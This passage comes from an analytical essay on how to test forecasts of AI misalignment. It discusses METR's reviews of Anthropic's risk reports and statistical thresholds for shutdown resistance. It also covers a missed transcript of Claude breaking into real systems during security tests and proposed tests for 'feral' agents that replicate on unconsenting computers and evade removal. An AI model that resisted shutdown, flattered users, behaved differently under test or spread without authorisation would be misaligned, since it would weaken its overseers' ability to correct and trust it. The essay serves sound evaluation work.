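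Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are yes-or-no rules. The shutdown tests in particular need a numerical limit. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent resists shutdown less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without resistance, under conditions that resemble real use. The thresholds also mainly address escape, so an agent could meet all of them while customers kept selecting for flattery.

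### What only developers can see

Outsiders can trace many open models and test the behaviour of commercial ones. They usually can't see discarded versions, the rewards used in training, or which customers switched models. Developers hold most of the data needed to distinguish the effects of selection from those of training.

METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, has had to work with such limits. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

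Jurkovic and colleagues judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment. If models have caused no catastrophe mainly because they aren't capable enough, their record is weak evidence for the domestication argument's claim that human selection has made them docile.

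Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues from descent, claiming that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The inference is reasonable if the new models inherited the relevant traits and retraining did not change them. Testing this would require taking the same measurements on both generations. The report also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make such measurements less reliable.

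METR later had much wider access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with access to private data, evaluators and a company can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that is open to interpretation.

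Even a developer can overlook evidence in its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found a fourth in relevant transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also made major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

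In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access. Publishing the evidence would partly answer this objection because readers would depend less on METR's judgment, though they would still depend on Anthropic to release the right data.

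For each generation, a company could publish the average test score of all the variants it tried, of those it kept, and of the versions it derived from them, without revealing how its models work. With the same figures for a randomly chosen control group, outsiders could calculate how much of the change came from selection. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Repeating the same measurements at these companies every year would provide the long record needed to test the forecasts.

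### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Both forecasts are hard to refute. The one by Müller and his co-authors applies only if AI evolves in an open environment, so if no disaster happens, supporters can say that AI isn't evolving that way yet. Boudry and Friederich's forecast applies only while people control AI's reproduction, so if a model turns against its owners, supporters of the forecast can say that people had already lost control.

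Forecasters should define a forecast's condition without referring to the outcome it predicts. In Boudry and Friederich's forecast, the condition of human control could be defined to mean that people approve every version before release and can withdraw it within a day. If models became harder to correct while a company met that standard, the result would count against the forecast.

According to *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, feral AI would require computers to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. But "completely" is too strict. An agent living on stolen computers could be feral even though it used electricity that people supply, just as rats aren't domesticated merely because they eat people's food.

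A more practical condition might be that 1,000 copies of an agent run for 30 days on computers whose owners haven't agreed to host them, and that the agents themselves start at least three successive generations. The forecast could then be that the share of copies able to survive a standard removal tool will double within the next 100 days. If an independent panel decided that the condition had been met, and the share did not double, the forecast would have failed.

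The condition might never be met, so forecasters should also state how likely they think it is to be met by a certain date. Suppose one gives a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2030 and another gives 5 per cent. If it hasn't been met by then, their Brier scores, which are the squared differences between forecast and result, will be 0.36 and 0.0025. The second forecaster's lower score is better, but neither will have learned how feral AI would behave.

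Müller and colleagues advise "restrained confidence" about timing because AI companies are secretive and progress may speed itself up. Those are good reasons to give a wide range of dates. They can argue for acting early as a precaution without giving a date, but they would need one to claim that the danger is close.

The three authors claim that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, even in very simple systems. Researchers can test this without waiting for feral AI, by running such systems safely on a sealed computer. "Reliably" could mean that cheating evolves in at least eight of ten populations, in environments chosen by people who don't know which result the authors want. If it evolved in only three, the forecast for feral AI would lose much of its support.

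A similar experiment could test Boudry and Friederich's forecast. Researchers could select agents for obedience over many generations, then check how the agents behave when nothing suggests they are being watched. If most populations became more obedient in the selection tests but harder to correct elsewhere, human selection would have failed while people were still fully in control.
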